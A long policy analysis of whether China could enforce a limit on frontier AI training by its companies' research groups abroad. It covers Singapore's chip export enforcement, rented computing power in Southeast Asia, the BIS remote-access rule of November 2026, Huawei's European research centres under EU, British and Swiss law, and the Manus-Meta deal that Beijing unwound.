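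The government is taking the same approach to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia. The United States has blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms, while Singapore is checking end users and documents for breaches of its own law, according to Wong Pei Ting's *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). Garekar reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that American investigators had done little to help despite repeated requests, especially over Supermicro, an American company. The two governments have agreed to keep talking about both investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

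This approach would help Beijing little if it asked for help enforcing a restraint of its own. Fraud requires deceiving someone, and a Seed manager in Singapore who openly trained a model above a Chinese limit would have deceived nobody. A manager who hid the training run from ByteDance might have, but the company would first have to find out and complain.

### Training on rented chips

A laboratory needs chips to train a large model, and Singapore has little room for the data centres that house them. The government approved almost no new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they used so much land and electricity, and much of the demand moved to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Lawrence Wong said in CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026) that most of the chips companies record as sales to Singapore are bound for somewhere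 else.

Renting chips gets round the shortage, and would also let a Chinese firm train a model entirely outside China. For example, its Singapore subsidiary could lease computing power from a Malaysian data centre. Engineers in Singapore and San Jose would log in, load the data and code, start the run, and copy the finished weights to a server in Singapore. A Chinese limit that applied only within China would not cover any of these steps. Singaporean officials would know, at most, that a local company had bought a service abroad, and Malaysian officials would know only that a data centre had a customer.

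Chinese firms already train models on rented computing power in Southeast Asia. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with 15 hard drives each, holding 4.8 million gigabytes of data in all, to train models on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. The Wall Street Journal also reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta, and, in March 2026, that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 in Malaysia. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix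 ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba.

The smaller developers depend on foreign chips too. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the computing power it trains on and gives priority to overseas suppliers. Moonshot has looked well beyond Southeast Asia, and in early November it was reportedly seeking Nvidia chips through European neoclouds, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

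Nobody has published a reliable total for Chinese training abroad. Most of these figures come from unnamed sources and describe plans or single contracts. Data centres also use such chips to run finished models for customers, which a limit on training might not cover. In the best-documented cases, the engineers directing the work were in China, so Chinese officials could still question them. A group in Singapore could sign the same contracts and direct the work itself, leaving officials with no engineers in China to question.

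Beijing currently encourages its firms to build computing capacity abroad. Draft export controls that China's commerce ministry published in October would simplify licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A restraint that covered those centres would require a change of policy.

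### The American chip rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, American law treated buying chips and renting them differently. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, even one in Singapore, needed an American licence to buy advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed that requirement in 2023 and repeated it in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). But BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Seed's Singapore subsidiary could therefore rent thousands of data-centre chips that it could not have bought without a licence.

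A new BIS rule, in force since 19 November, mostly closes that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers a change of use, so a data centre that bought chips for a bank and later let ByteDance use them could need a licence too.

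BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The newer B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 would. At a typical efficiency of 40%, a cluster at the threshold would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the Treasury's threshold for investments in Chinese developers, and about ten years to perform 10^26, the threshold in California's law. The 36,000 chips that ByteDance reportedly planned to use in Malaysia would exceed the BIS threshold about a hundredfold.

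Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or under the rule they may "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, but exempts companies with American headquarters if their suppliers report the shipments. Garekar expects this to create a two-tier market in Singapore that favours American cloud companies. Commerce can impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

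The United States is neither the home nor the host state when a Beijing company trains a model in Johor, but it has influence because data centres want to keep buying American chips. Like the TikTok law, the rule applies to subsidiaries wherever they are incorporated.

Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre the week BIS announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power, The Business Times reports. The same article says the rule could push the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, into 2027. These forecasts came from unnamed insiders only a week after the rule took effect, and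 part of Z.AI's delay came from American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

The rule has some large gaps. It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which might include the one behind TikTok. These systems run on the same kinds of chip as language models, so someone would have to check that ByteDance was not using exempt chips for Doubao. BIS adds together the computing power of linked data centres, but a firm could rent a little under 12 million TPP from each of several unlinked ones and use the separate clusters for experiments, which take up much of a laboratory's computing power. Shell companies could hide the real customer. The rule depends on what the supplier knows, and it controls chips already abroad less tightly than new shipments. It also does not seem to cover chips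 that never leave the United States, so Seed's staff in San Jose could still rent them there.

The rule would be a poor substitute for a restraint in any case because, like earlier export controls, it sets no limit on capability. A Singapore start-up founded by former Seed researchers would have no Chinese parent and could train whatever it could afford. The rule also formally removes the unenforced Biden-era control on exporting model weights. Because the rule is meant to slow China down, Washington could relax it in a trade deal while Beijing was relying on it.

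### Singapore's interest in both powers

China is Singapore's largest partner in goods trade, and the United States is its largest foreign investor. In Beijing on 21 November, Lawrence Wong welcomed genuine Chinese investment but warned companies not to abuse Singapore's trusted position to get round American controls (Yew 2026, *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*). A few days earlier, he had offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). On 1 December, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted the country to set the standard for trusted AI data centres, according to AsiaOne.

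Singapore's help to Washington is therefore partly a way to secure its own supply of chips. *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments* (Yeo, 2026) reports that Wong was more concerned about the rule's effect on chips that companies and data centres in Singapore use themselves. Beijing has no comparable product to withhold, though it could pressure Singapore through trade and investment.

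If China alone restrained its firms, Singapore would have little reason to police Seed or Alibaba on China's behalf. It wants AI research, and Washington would not want it to enforce a Chinese limit that the United States had rejected. Singapore would most likely leave the matter to the two companies. If they cut their groups there, some staff would look for other work in the city, as Bing Lidong did when he left Alibaba. Singapore might even welcome them, as it welcomed Manus, an AI agent company that moved there from China, before Beijing intervened.

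Singapore would find it much easier to support a limit that Washington and Beijing had both accepted, and one backed by the United Nations would fit its usual practice. American licences could then require data centres to report large training runs, and Singapore has already said that American officials may check how chips are used. But Beijing might dislike American inspections of Chinese companies in Singapore as much as in San Jose. Both sides would probably accept Singaporean inspectors more readily, but Parliament would first have to pass a law for them to enforce.

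## Huawei's research centres in Europe

Huawei opened its first European research centre in Stockholm in 2000 and later reported more than 2,500 research staff in 13 European countries, according to Science|Business' *Commission confirms it is planning restrictions on Huawei in Horizon Europe*. A Huawei job advertisement gives figures of 2,000 researchers and 28 sites. Huawei does not publish how many of them work on AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Huawei* profile counts 4,891 AI papers by the company's researchers between 2015 and 2025, but does not sort them by site.

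Some of the places that Huawei calls laboratories do no research. In April 2026 it opened an "AI Lab" in Kuala Lumpur and called it the first centre of its kind outside China. Staff there show Huawei's products to customers, help Malaysian businesses develop AI applications and train people to use them, according to CRN Asia's *Huawei plants its most significant AI flag outside China in Malaysia*. Huawei also has showrooms like this in Europe, such as the "joint innovation hub" near Zurich where it and the mobile operator Sunrise demonstrate uses of 5G. The hub is separate from Huawei's Zurich research centre.

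### Munich, Zurich, Paris and Britain

Munich is the largest centre, with more than 400 researchers by Science|Business' count. One team in its Marconi Laboratory researches "next-generation AI models", but according to Huawei's *Marconi Laboratory* page, all the team's work aims to improve Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, and Kunpeng, its server processors. Huawei depends on Ascend because American sanctions have cut it off from Nvidia's best chips and from the most advanced chip factories abroad.

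The Zurich centre dates from 2018 and belongs to Huawei's Swiss subsidiary. Huawei gives the number of researchers there as more than 100 on its Swiss website and more than 160 in a 2025 job advertisement. Over 20 of them form an AI group, which studies designs for future AI chips, such as stacking memory on the processor to shorten the distance data travels. In autumn 2025 the Zurich laboratory that includes this group released SINQ, a technique that stores a language model's weights in fewer bits. SINQ cuts the memory the model needs by 60% to 70%, so it can run on cheaper hardware.

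Huawei's French research began with a mathematics centre in Boulogne-Billancourt, outside Paris, which opened with over 80 researchers, all with doctorates, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei opens Mathematics Research Center in France*. Huawei already had more than 200 researchers in France when it added the Lagrange centre, for about 30 mathematicians, in 2020, according to its press release (Huawei, 2020). Some of this work is far from any product. For example, *Join Huawei in Paris or London* (Bordg, 2024) advertised jobs translating topos theory, a branch of pure mathematics, into a form that a computer can check. The Paris group closest to frontier AI is an infrastructure team whose researchers, according to Huawei's *Numerical Computing Researcher / Expert* advertisement, look for more efficient ways to do the arithmetic of training and running large models, such as using less precise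 numbers where this does little harm.

In Britain, Huawei's research company has more than 300 staff in Cambridge, Edinburgh, Ipswich and London, according to Huawei's *Gender Pay Gap Report UK 2025/6*. The University of Edinburgh set up a laboratory on data management with Huawei in 2017, according to a press release on the university's website (University of Edinburgh, 2024). Huawei has also hired Martin Schell, who directed a leading German institute for photonics (the use of light to carry data), to run research at its Bragg Research Center in Britain. The move worried the German government, according to ORBIT, which cites Nikkei Asia. Photonics is used in telecoms, but it can also link the chips in an AI cluster.

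There is little sign that Huawei is leaving Europe. Bristol is listed in an older Huawei company profile but not in the 2026 report, so the site has probably closed, though there seems to have been no announcement. In 2020 Huawei won permission for a £1 billion photonics centre near Cambridge with about 400 jobs, according to Huawei Update's *UK approves Huawei’s establishment of an R&D and manufacturing centre in Cambridge*. Huawei's whole British research company now has just over 300 staff, so that plan can't have gone ahead in full. The clearest retreat is in manufacturing, where Huawei's new factory near Strasbourg stands idle and may be sold, according to Brandsit's *Huawei and the dream of Strasbourg*.

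### How close the work is to frontier AI

Most of Huawei's European AI research supports large models without producing them. It still matters because Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, and better arithmetic is one of the few ways to make up the difference. If China limited the number of operations in a training run, research like that in Paris and Zurich would also help Huawei build a better model within the limit.

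The exception is London, where Huawei was recruiting in July 2026 for research on agents that remember what they have done over long periods, learn by trial and error, and improve the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools. Huawei's *Research Scientist/Engineer* (2026) advertisement calls this kind of continuous self-improvement "an essential path toward artificial general intelligence". Huawei researchers had already worked with University College London on Agent K, a system published in 2024 that enters data-science competitions by itself. An agent can become more capable through this kind of self-improvement without any new training of the underlying model, so a restraint based on training runs would miss much of the London work.

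Huawei's flagship language model, Pangu, comes from China. In October 2025 Huawei advertised worldwide for AI talent to build a leading model, according to IT Home's *Huawei recruits top AI talents worldwide* (2025). KrASIA's *Huawei doubles down on AI research* (2025) reported that by December the company had a new foundation-model unit inside 2012 Laboratories, its central research arm. Huawei has confirmed the unit exists but given few details, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese tech giant bolsters AI ambitions with new foundation model division*.

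No public document shows European staff in the new unit. The closest known link is Noah's Ark Lab, which is also part of 2012 Laboratories and has offices in London and Paris, according to LabIndex's *Huawei* entry. Wang Yunhe directed both Noah's Ark and the Pangu project until leaving Huawei this year, DIGITIMES reports, so for a time he was responsible for both the flagship model and some European researchers.

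Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, now controls Pangu's direction. In June 2026 he presented openPangu 2.0, whose larger version has 505 billion parameters, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit*. Huawei designed the model's training for Ascend, the platform that the Munich and Zurich groups exist to improve, and promoted its abilities as an agent, which is the London group's area of research. Yu's unit very likely uses some work from Europe, probably chip designs, numerical methods and ideas for agents, but Huawei could go on training Pangu if every European centre closed.

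### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The developer must document how it trained the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's weights from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

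But the act does not cap capability, and it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Huawei could train a very powerful model in Munich, sell it only in China and, on the most natural reading, have no obligations to the Commission. It is less clear whether the act covers models used inside the company. Its preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes, but adds that models in the highest risk class should always meet their obligations. If engineers in Munich used such a model every day to design chips, the Commission could argue that the act applied.

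The act can also apply before release. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which may be before training begins, because companies plan their computing power in advance. Huawei reached that scale in 2025 with Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion parameters and which it trained on 13.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual estimate multiplies these two numbers by six:

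6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.07 × 10^25 operations.

The duty to notify applies only to developers who place their models on the EU market, so a company with no plans to do so is exempt. Huawei's licence for the openPangu models it released in 2025 forbids their use in the EU. European officials can still examine models that anyone can download, but only after the research is over. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

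Data protection law applies earlier. In August 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to suspend that use. German or French regulators could act against Huawei in the same way if it trained a model on personal data unlawfully, but not because the model was too capable.

The EU's export controls have covered advanced computing chips since November 2025, so the Marconi Laboratory may need a licence to send some of its chip research results to Shenzhen. The rules exempt published knowledge and basic scientific research, and they don't list ordinary training code or model weights. As in Singapore, the controls would not stop the research itself.

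National governments, not the Commission, decide whether to block foreign investments, and some look closely at who owns the buyer. In 2022 Germany stopped a Swedish company from buying a chip factory in Dortmund because the buyer's parent company was Chinese. But France and Germany screen purchases of existing businesses, and Huawei mostly built its own centres and hired its own staff. EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 on a new regulation that will oblige every member state to screen investments in sensitive technologies. It would not give anyone the power to supervise a laboratory's research.

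EU research funding used to give the European Commission more information about Huawei's work, because partners in funded projects must report their activities and results to it. Huawei has taken part in 53 projects under the EU's research programmes, according to Science|Business, and in 2023 the Commission confirmed 13 agreements under the current programme, Horizon Europe (Brussels Signal, 2023). The sums were small, however. Mobile World Live, citing the Financial Times, put Huawei's share of Horizon Europe at €3.9 million, while the company spent about 180 billion yuan (over €20 billion) on research in 2024 alone.

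The EU has since closed much of the programme to Chinese organisations. Science|Business' *Here’s how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year* (2026) reports that the EU barred them from projects close to the market in 2023 and from most other research projects in 2026, to prevent unwanted transfers of European intellectual property. The rules are looser for a Chinese firm's European subsidiaries. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) bars companies in Europe controlled by China or a Chinese firm from near-market projects in AI and nine other critical fields only where the individual call says so. A separate rule excludes high-risk suppliers of mobile network equipment, and anything they own or control, from projects on communication networks. The Commission put Huawei in that category in 2023. A Huawei team in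 Munich could therefore still apply for some AI research grants, though the application would probably fail. Organisations excluded from funding also no longer file the reports that EU grants require.

The EU's 2024 guidance on research security is not binding and concerns universities and public funders more than companies. It may lead a German university to turn down a joint project with Huawei, which could matter because Huawei has had more than 228 research collaborations in Germany since 2006, according to the Czech Academy of Sciences' *EU relations with China Restricting Chinese access to EU research funding*. But the guidance would not stop Huawei from doing the same research with its own employees.

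Member states also disagree about Huawei, as *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe revisited* (Rühlig, 2025) found for telecoms networks. Sweden banned Huawei's 5G equipment in 2020, while Hungary has welcomed the company. If one government became hostile to a Huawei laboratory, the company could move the work to a friendlier member state, and staff with EU citizenship could follow without a visa.

### The United Kingdom

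Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models but relies on developers to cooperate. The most relevant statute is the National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022. Under it, anyone buying more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, must first get government approval. Ministers can also review and block many other deals.

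These powers cover assets as well as companies, and assets include ideas and know-how. The first deal that ministers blocked under the act, in July 2022, was a licence that would have let a Beijing company use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology. Ministers could review a new agreement between Huawei and the University of Edinburgh if it gave Huawei rights over the university's inventions. They could also, in principle, stop the British subsidiary from transferring its patents to Shenzhen, because the act has no general exception for deals within a corporate group.

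So the act gives ministers more influence over research than EU investment screening gives Brussels, but only when someone acquires something. Huawei's London agents team could write its own software on its own computers for years without a transaction for ministers to review. Visa rules affect research more directly, because many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects, including Chinese citizens, need security clearance before they start. That check is on the person, and British staff don't need it.

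Huawei's experience in Britain shows that a government can restrict a company's products without restricting its research. In 2022 ministers ordered mobile operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. They took no such action against Huawei's British research company, which in March 2026 described its growth since 2017 as steady.

### Switzerland

The AI Act does not apply in Switzerland, so the Zurich centre would come under it only if Huawei put a model on the EU market. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and write a narrower law to accompany it, rather than copy the act. Like the act, the convention exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them might interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

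Switzerland long had no general screening of foreign investment. In December 2025 its parliament passed a first law, which covers takeovers by investors that a foreign state controls. Huawei founded its Zurich centre itself, so the centre was not a takeover. To apply the law to Huawei at all, the Swiss authorities would also have to decide whether a foreign state controls the company, which says that its employees own it. Swiss export controls, like the EU's, might apply to the centre's chip designs.

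Horizon Europe's limits on Chinese-controlled companies apply to projects in Zurich as well as in Munich and Cambridge, because Switzerland joined the whole of the programme in 2025, according to UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy*, and Britain is also a member.

### Closing a European laboratory from Shenzhen

European authorities would hear of a Chinese-owned laboratory mainly when it sold a model, applied for a grant or bought something. They might also learn of it through data protection, export licences, visas or an early notification under the AI Act. None of these would let them stop a training run for breaking a limit set in Beijing. China would have to enforce the limit through Huawei's management, as it would with ByteDance in California.

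Closing a research centre would take longer in Europe. A German works council can demand compensation for staff when an employer closes a site, and in France a large round of redundancies needs a plan approved by the labour authorities. Huawei could stop the research immediately but would go on paying the researchers for months. That might help China, since people on Huawei's payroll can't simply start work for a competitor.

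Huawei could also restrict where its researchers work after they leave, which ByteDance generally can't do in California. Germany permits agreements not to join a competitor for up to two years if the employer pays at least half of the former salary, and British and Swiss courts also enforce such agreements within limits. A company of Huawei's size could afford this for 400 researchers in Munich. However, a German agreement binds the employee only as far as it protects a legitimate business interest of the employer. Keeping chip designs from a rival would count, but keeping a researcher out of frontier AI because China had promised to slow down might not, particularly if Huawei had left the field itself.

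European governments would have as little reason as Singapore to help if only China restrained itself. In Zurich, for example, Huawei's former staff could apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have offices there. The EU could even resist through its blocking statute, written in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, which forbids EU companies, including foreign-owned subsidiaries, to comply with the foreign laws it lists. It lists only American laws, and adding a Chinese AI law would be a hostile step that Brussels would probably not bother to take as long as Europe was gaining the researchers.

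A restraint that both Washington and Beijing had accepted would be more attractive, but the EU, Britain and Switzerland would each still have to legislate. The EU would have to narrow the AI Act's research exemption, and the original act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Britain could legislate faster if its government had a majority. In Switzerland, 50,000 signatures are enough to force a referendum on a new law. Until all three had legislated, a Chinese or American company could train a model above the limit wherever the law had not yet changed.

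## Manus: how China stopped the sale of a company that had moved to Singapore

If host states would not enforce a Chinese limit, China would have to rely on whatever power it had over the people and companies involved. The Manus case of 2026 is the best evidence of how strong that power can be. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, had moved to Singapore and sold itself to the American company Meta for about $2 billion. Four months after the sale, Beijing ordered the parties to undo it, and they did.

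### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus is an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding. Xiao Hong, who had earlier built software tools in Wuhan, founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022, and its engineers developed the first version of Manus, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis from a Chinese disputes lawyer's perspective. A sister company in Singapore followed around 2023. When Manus came out in March 2025, its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, said it ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Because Butterfly Effect had built software around other companies' models, a limit on training frontier models would not have covered its work.

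That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment and one of its partners joined the board. The US Treasury, which restricts American investment in Chinese AI, began an inquiry. According to Caixin's *新加坡谈Manus* (2026), Butterfly Effect moved its core team to Singapore and closed its operating companies in China in July 2025 to avoid that inquiry. American rules therefore helped push the company out of China. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

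On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta and would continue to operate from Singapore. On paper, this was an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. Neither side disclosed the price, but the press put it at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

### The inquiry and the order

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology exports, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. It never announced a finding under any of them. Meta said in March that the deal met all legal requirements.

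The same month, officials called Xiao and Ji to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters' sources, cited by Quartz (2026). The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance to stay, not a formal exit ban. A person who has only been advised to stay has no legal order to challenge. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. But Xiao and Ji stayed, and Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported in October that the authorities had lifted the restrictions on both men, so some restriction very probably existed.

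On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, published a one-sentence decision prohibiting the acquisition and requiring the parties to withdraw it. The decision came from the NDRC office that reviews foreign investment for threats to national security. According to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm O'Melveny, this was the first time China had used these review powers to undo a deal that had already closed.

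O'Melveny explains why the authorities probably chose a security review. Rules on technology exports and data can stop a transfer but do not let officials reverse a change of ownership. The competition regulator could have intervened, but only with evidence of harm to competition, and it would have had to publish its reasons. A security review requires neither, and no one can appeal against the result.

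It is less clear how an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one counts as foreign investment in China. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China that foreigners make "directly or indirectly". Chambers suggests that the authorities treated Manus as a single business that began in Beijing and kept the same product and team after the move, so that buying the Singapore company was an indirect investment in a Chinese business. Chambers acknowledges that this is a reconstruction. By December 2025 Butterfly Effect had closed its Chinese operations, and the NDRC has never explained what investment inside China remained for it to review.

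Many lawyers have drawn conclusions from the decision's use of the word "project". O'Melveny notes that the NDRC referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than a company, as if to show that it was looking past corporate formalities. But the Chinese phrase is ambiguous. Xinhua's official English report, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), has "the Manus acquisition project", which could simply mean the purchase. On either reading, the NDRC named no legal entity and so avoided the question of corporate nationality on which Belgium lost the *Barcelona Traction* case.

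A Chinese restraint could use similar wording. A limit on "projects" would cover all of Seed's work on a model, whichever subsidiary employed the researchers. But foreign governments would struggle to verify such a limit, because they would have to rely on Beijing's account of where a project began and ended.

### Undoing the sale

Former Manus employees kept working in Meta's Singapore office while the company's founders were in China. In early June, Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data and told its own employees to move their projects off the Manus platform, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). The founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy Manus back.

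The original investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent and the Chinese venture capital firm HongShan (also called HSG), eventually raised new funds and bought the shares back from Meta, Lianhe Zaobao reports. On 11 August Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta and deleting some of the data it had collected under Meta's ownership, so they would need to back up and restore some of their data.

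In October Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million in a round led by the Chinese private equity firm Boyu Capital and the investment firm IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao puts the company's valuation at $4 billion, twice what Meta is thought to have paid, and says its owners are now mainly Chinese investors. AsiaOne, citing The Information, reports that by June the company was considering a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a stock market listing in Hong Kong. The listing process will not begin before 2027.

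Manus's staff have mostly stayed abroad. In early December the company still had an office with about a hundred employees in Singapore's Tanjong Pagar district, and it had kept its operations in Japan and San Francisco, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). Xiao is still chief executive and has travelled between China and Singapore, where he was when Manus released its second version in September. But all 17 jobs the company advertised in October were in Beijing, and it is developing a product for the Chinese market. If the Chinese government wanted something from Manus now, it could work through Chinese shareholders and a growing Beijing office, neither of which it had while Meta owned the company.

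It is less clear who has the technology. Manus must have its code, since it has released a new version, but neither company has said publicly whether Meta kept a copy. Meta also had access to the product and its engineers for about five months, and no order could erase anything its staff learned in that time. China recovered the company, but Meta may still have some of what China wanted to keep out of American hands.

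### What gave Beijing its hold

China's most effective pressure was probably keeping the two founders in the country. Xiao and Ji were Chinese citizens who had gone to Beijing when officials called them. They were also the people Meta had most wanted to hire, so as long as they could not leave, Meta had a company without its leaders. There is no public evidence of what officials told them or whether it affected the price.

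The authorities justified their intervention by the technology's origin. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought Beijing was concerned about where the early research took place and who would control the core technology once Meta absorbed it. Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* summarises a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, which said China was not stopping AI companies from going abroad. The commentary objected that Manus had used Chinese resources to develop its product, presented itself as Singaporean and then tried to sell to foreigners. The complaint has some merit, but the technology was fairly ordinary by export-control standards. Chambers notes that China's list of controlled technologies covers AI interfaces designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages, and that no public evidence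 shows Manus's software falls within it.

Meta also had a commercial reason to comply. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese retailers and games companies advertise on them to reach customers abroad, and Meta reported about $18 billion of revenue from China in 2024, a little over a tenth of its total. Beijing could have told those advertisers to go elsewhere, though this would have hurt Chinese exporters and there is no public sign that anyone threatened it. The $2 billion acquisition was small compared with the revenue at risk. Other governments have also used access to their markets to block foreign deals. In 2001 the European Commission stopped General Electric from merging with Honeywell, another American company, because of the merger's likely effect in Europe.

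Beijing could also count on Chinese investors to buy the company back. Without them, the order would have been much harder to carry out. Someone close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that everyone gained from the outcome. This person had an interest in saying so, but the early investors had already profited from the original sale, Meta got its money back, and the founders ended up running a more valuable company.

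China seems to have had less leverage when it later intervened in a Japanese deal. SoftBank had agreed to buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB for $5.4 billion, and Chinese authorities blocked the purchase because it included operations in China. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the two companies are considering leaving those operations out. Their managers and most of their assets are outside China, so they can give up the part that China controls and still complete the rest of the deal. Manus had no Chinese operations left to give up, but its founders could not leave China.

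### Singapore's response

Singapore's government did not comment publicly for more than two months after the order. On 6 July Chee Hong Tat, the minister for national development, said the government had had no need to comment because nothing in the affair had broken Singaporean law. He said Singapore respected the national security concerns of both China and the United States, and that it was up to a technology company's home country to decide whether the company could leave for Singapore (English account in China Economic Review, *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

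Chee's remarks conceded a good deal to Beijing. Singapore had accepted Manus a year earlier without any public sign of Chinese approval, and he was now saying that China could give or refuse that approval. But he was talking about companies leaving their home country, and did not suggest that China could decide what a company did once it had settled in Singapore. In practice, the government did not have to take sides, because Meta and the investors agreed on a buyback and nobody asked a Singaporean court to enforce the Chinese order. If Meta had refused, the NDRC would have had no power over the shares of a Singapore company, and a court there would have had little reason to enforce the order.

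The affair added to an older suspicion of "Singapore-washing", which Yew explains as using Singapore to hide a company's Chinese links or to route business through the country. The term is mostly used for firms trying to get around American rules. Manus faced the accusation from both the United States and China, since the US Treasury had looked into whether it was Chinese and Beijing then insisted that it was. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Chinese state media called the same conduct "bath-style" expansion abroad. Lawrence Wong's complaint in November concerned only firms that evade American chip controls, so companies like Manus still seem welcome in Singapore.

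### Keeping technology in and stopping research

Beijing succeeded in getting Manus to continue its work under different owners. A restraint on frontier AI would instead require a group abroad to stop or reduce its research. The buyback was attractive because everyone could make money from it, but researchers whose project Beijing closed would get nothing comparable.

The case is most relevant to a company that tries to escape a restraint by leaving China. Suppose China capped the models its firms could train, and the founders of a Beijing laboratory moved it to Singapore and sold it to an American company that faced no such cap. The security review that stopped Meta from buying Manus could stop that sale too. Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, advises in *The Meta-Manus deal* that moving a headquarters or winding down operations in China may not exempt a deal from the review. China has since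 added a regulation on investment abroad and wider travel restrictions. But if a laboratory moved without selling itself, the reviewers would have no sale to prohibit.

### A foreign citizen in Seattle

Seed's group in Seattle is a harder case. Suppose its leader is an American who has never worked in China, and Beijing wants the group to stop.

The law that Beijing used against Manus would not apply to the Seattle group, because no foreigner is buying anything and the group already belongs to a Chinese company, ByteDance. Beijing would not need the law, because officials could instruct ByteDance, whereas Butterfly Effect had no parent company in China. Beijing therefore has a stronger hold on the Seattle project than it ever had on Manus.

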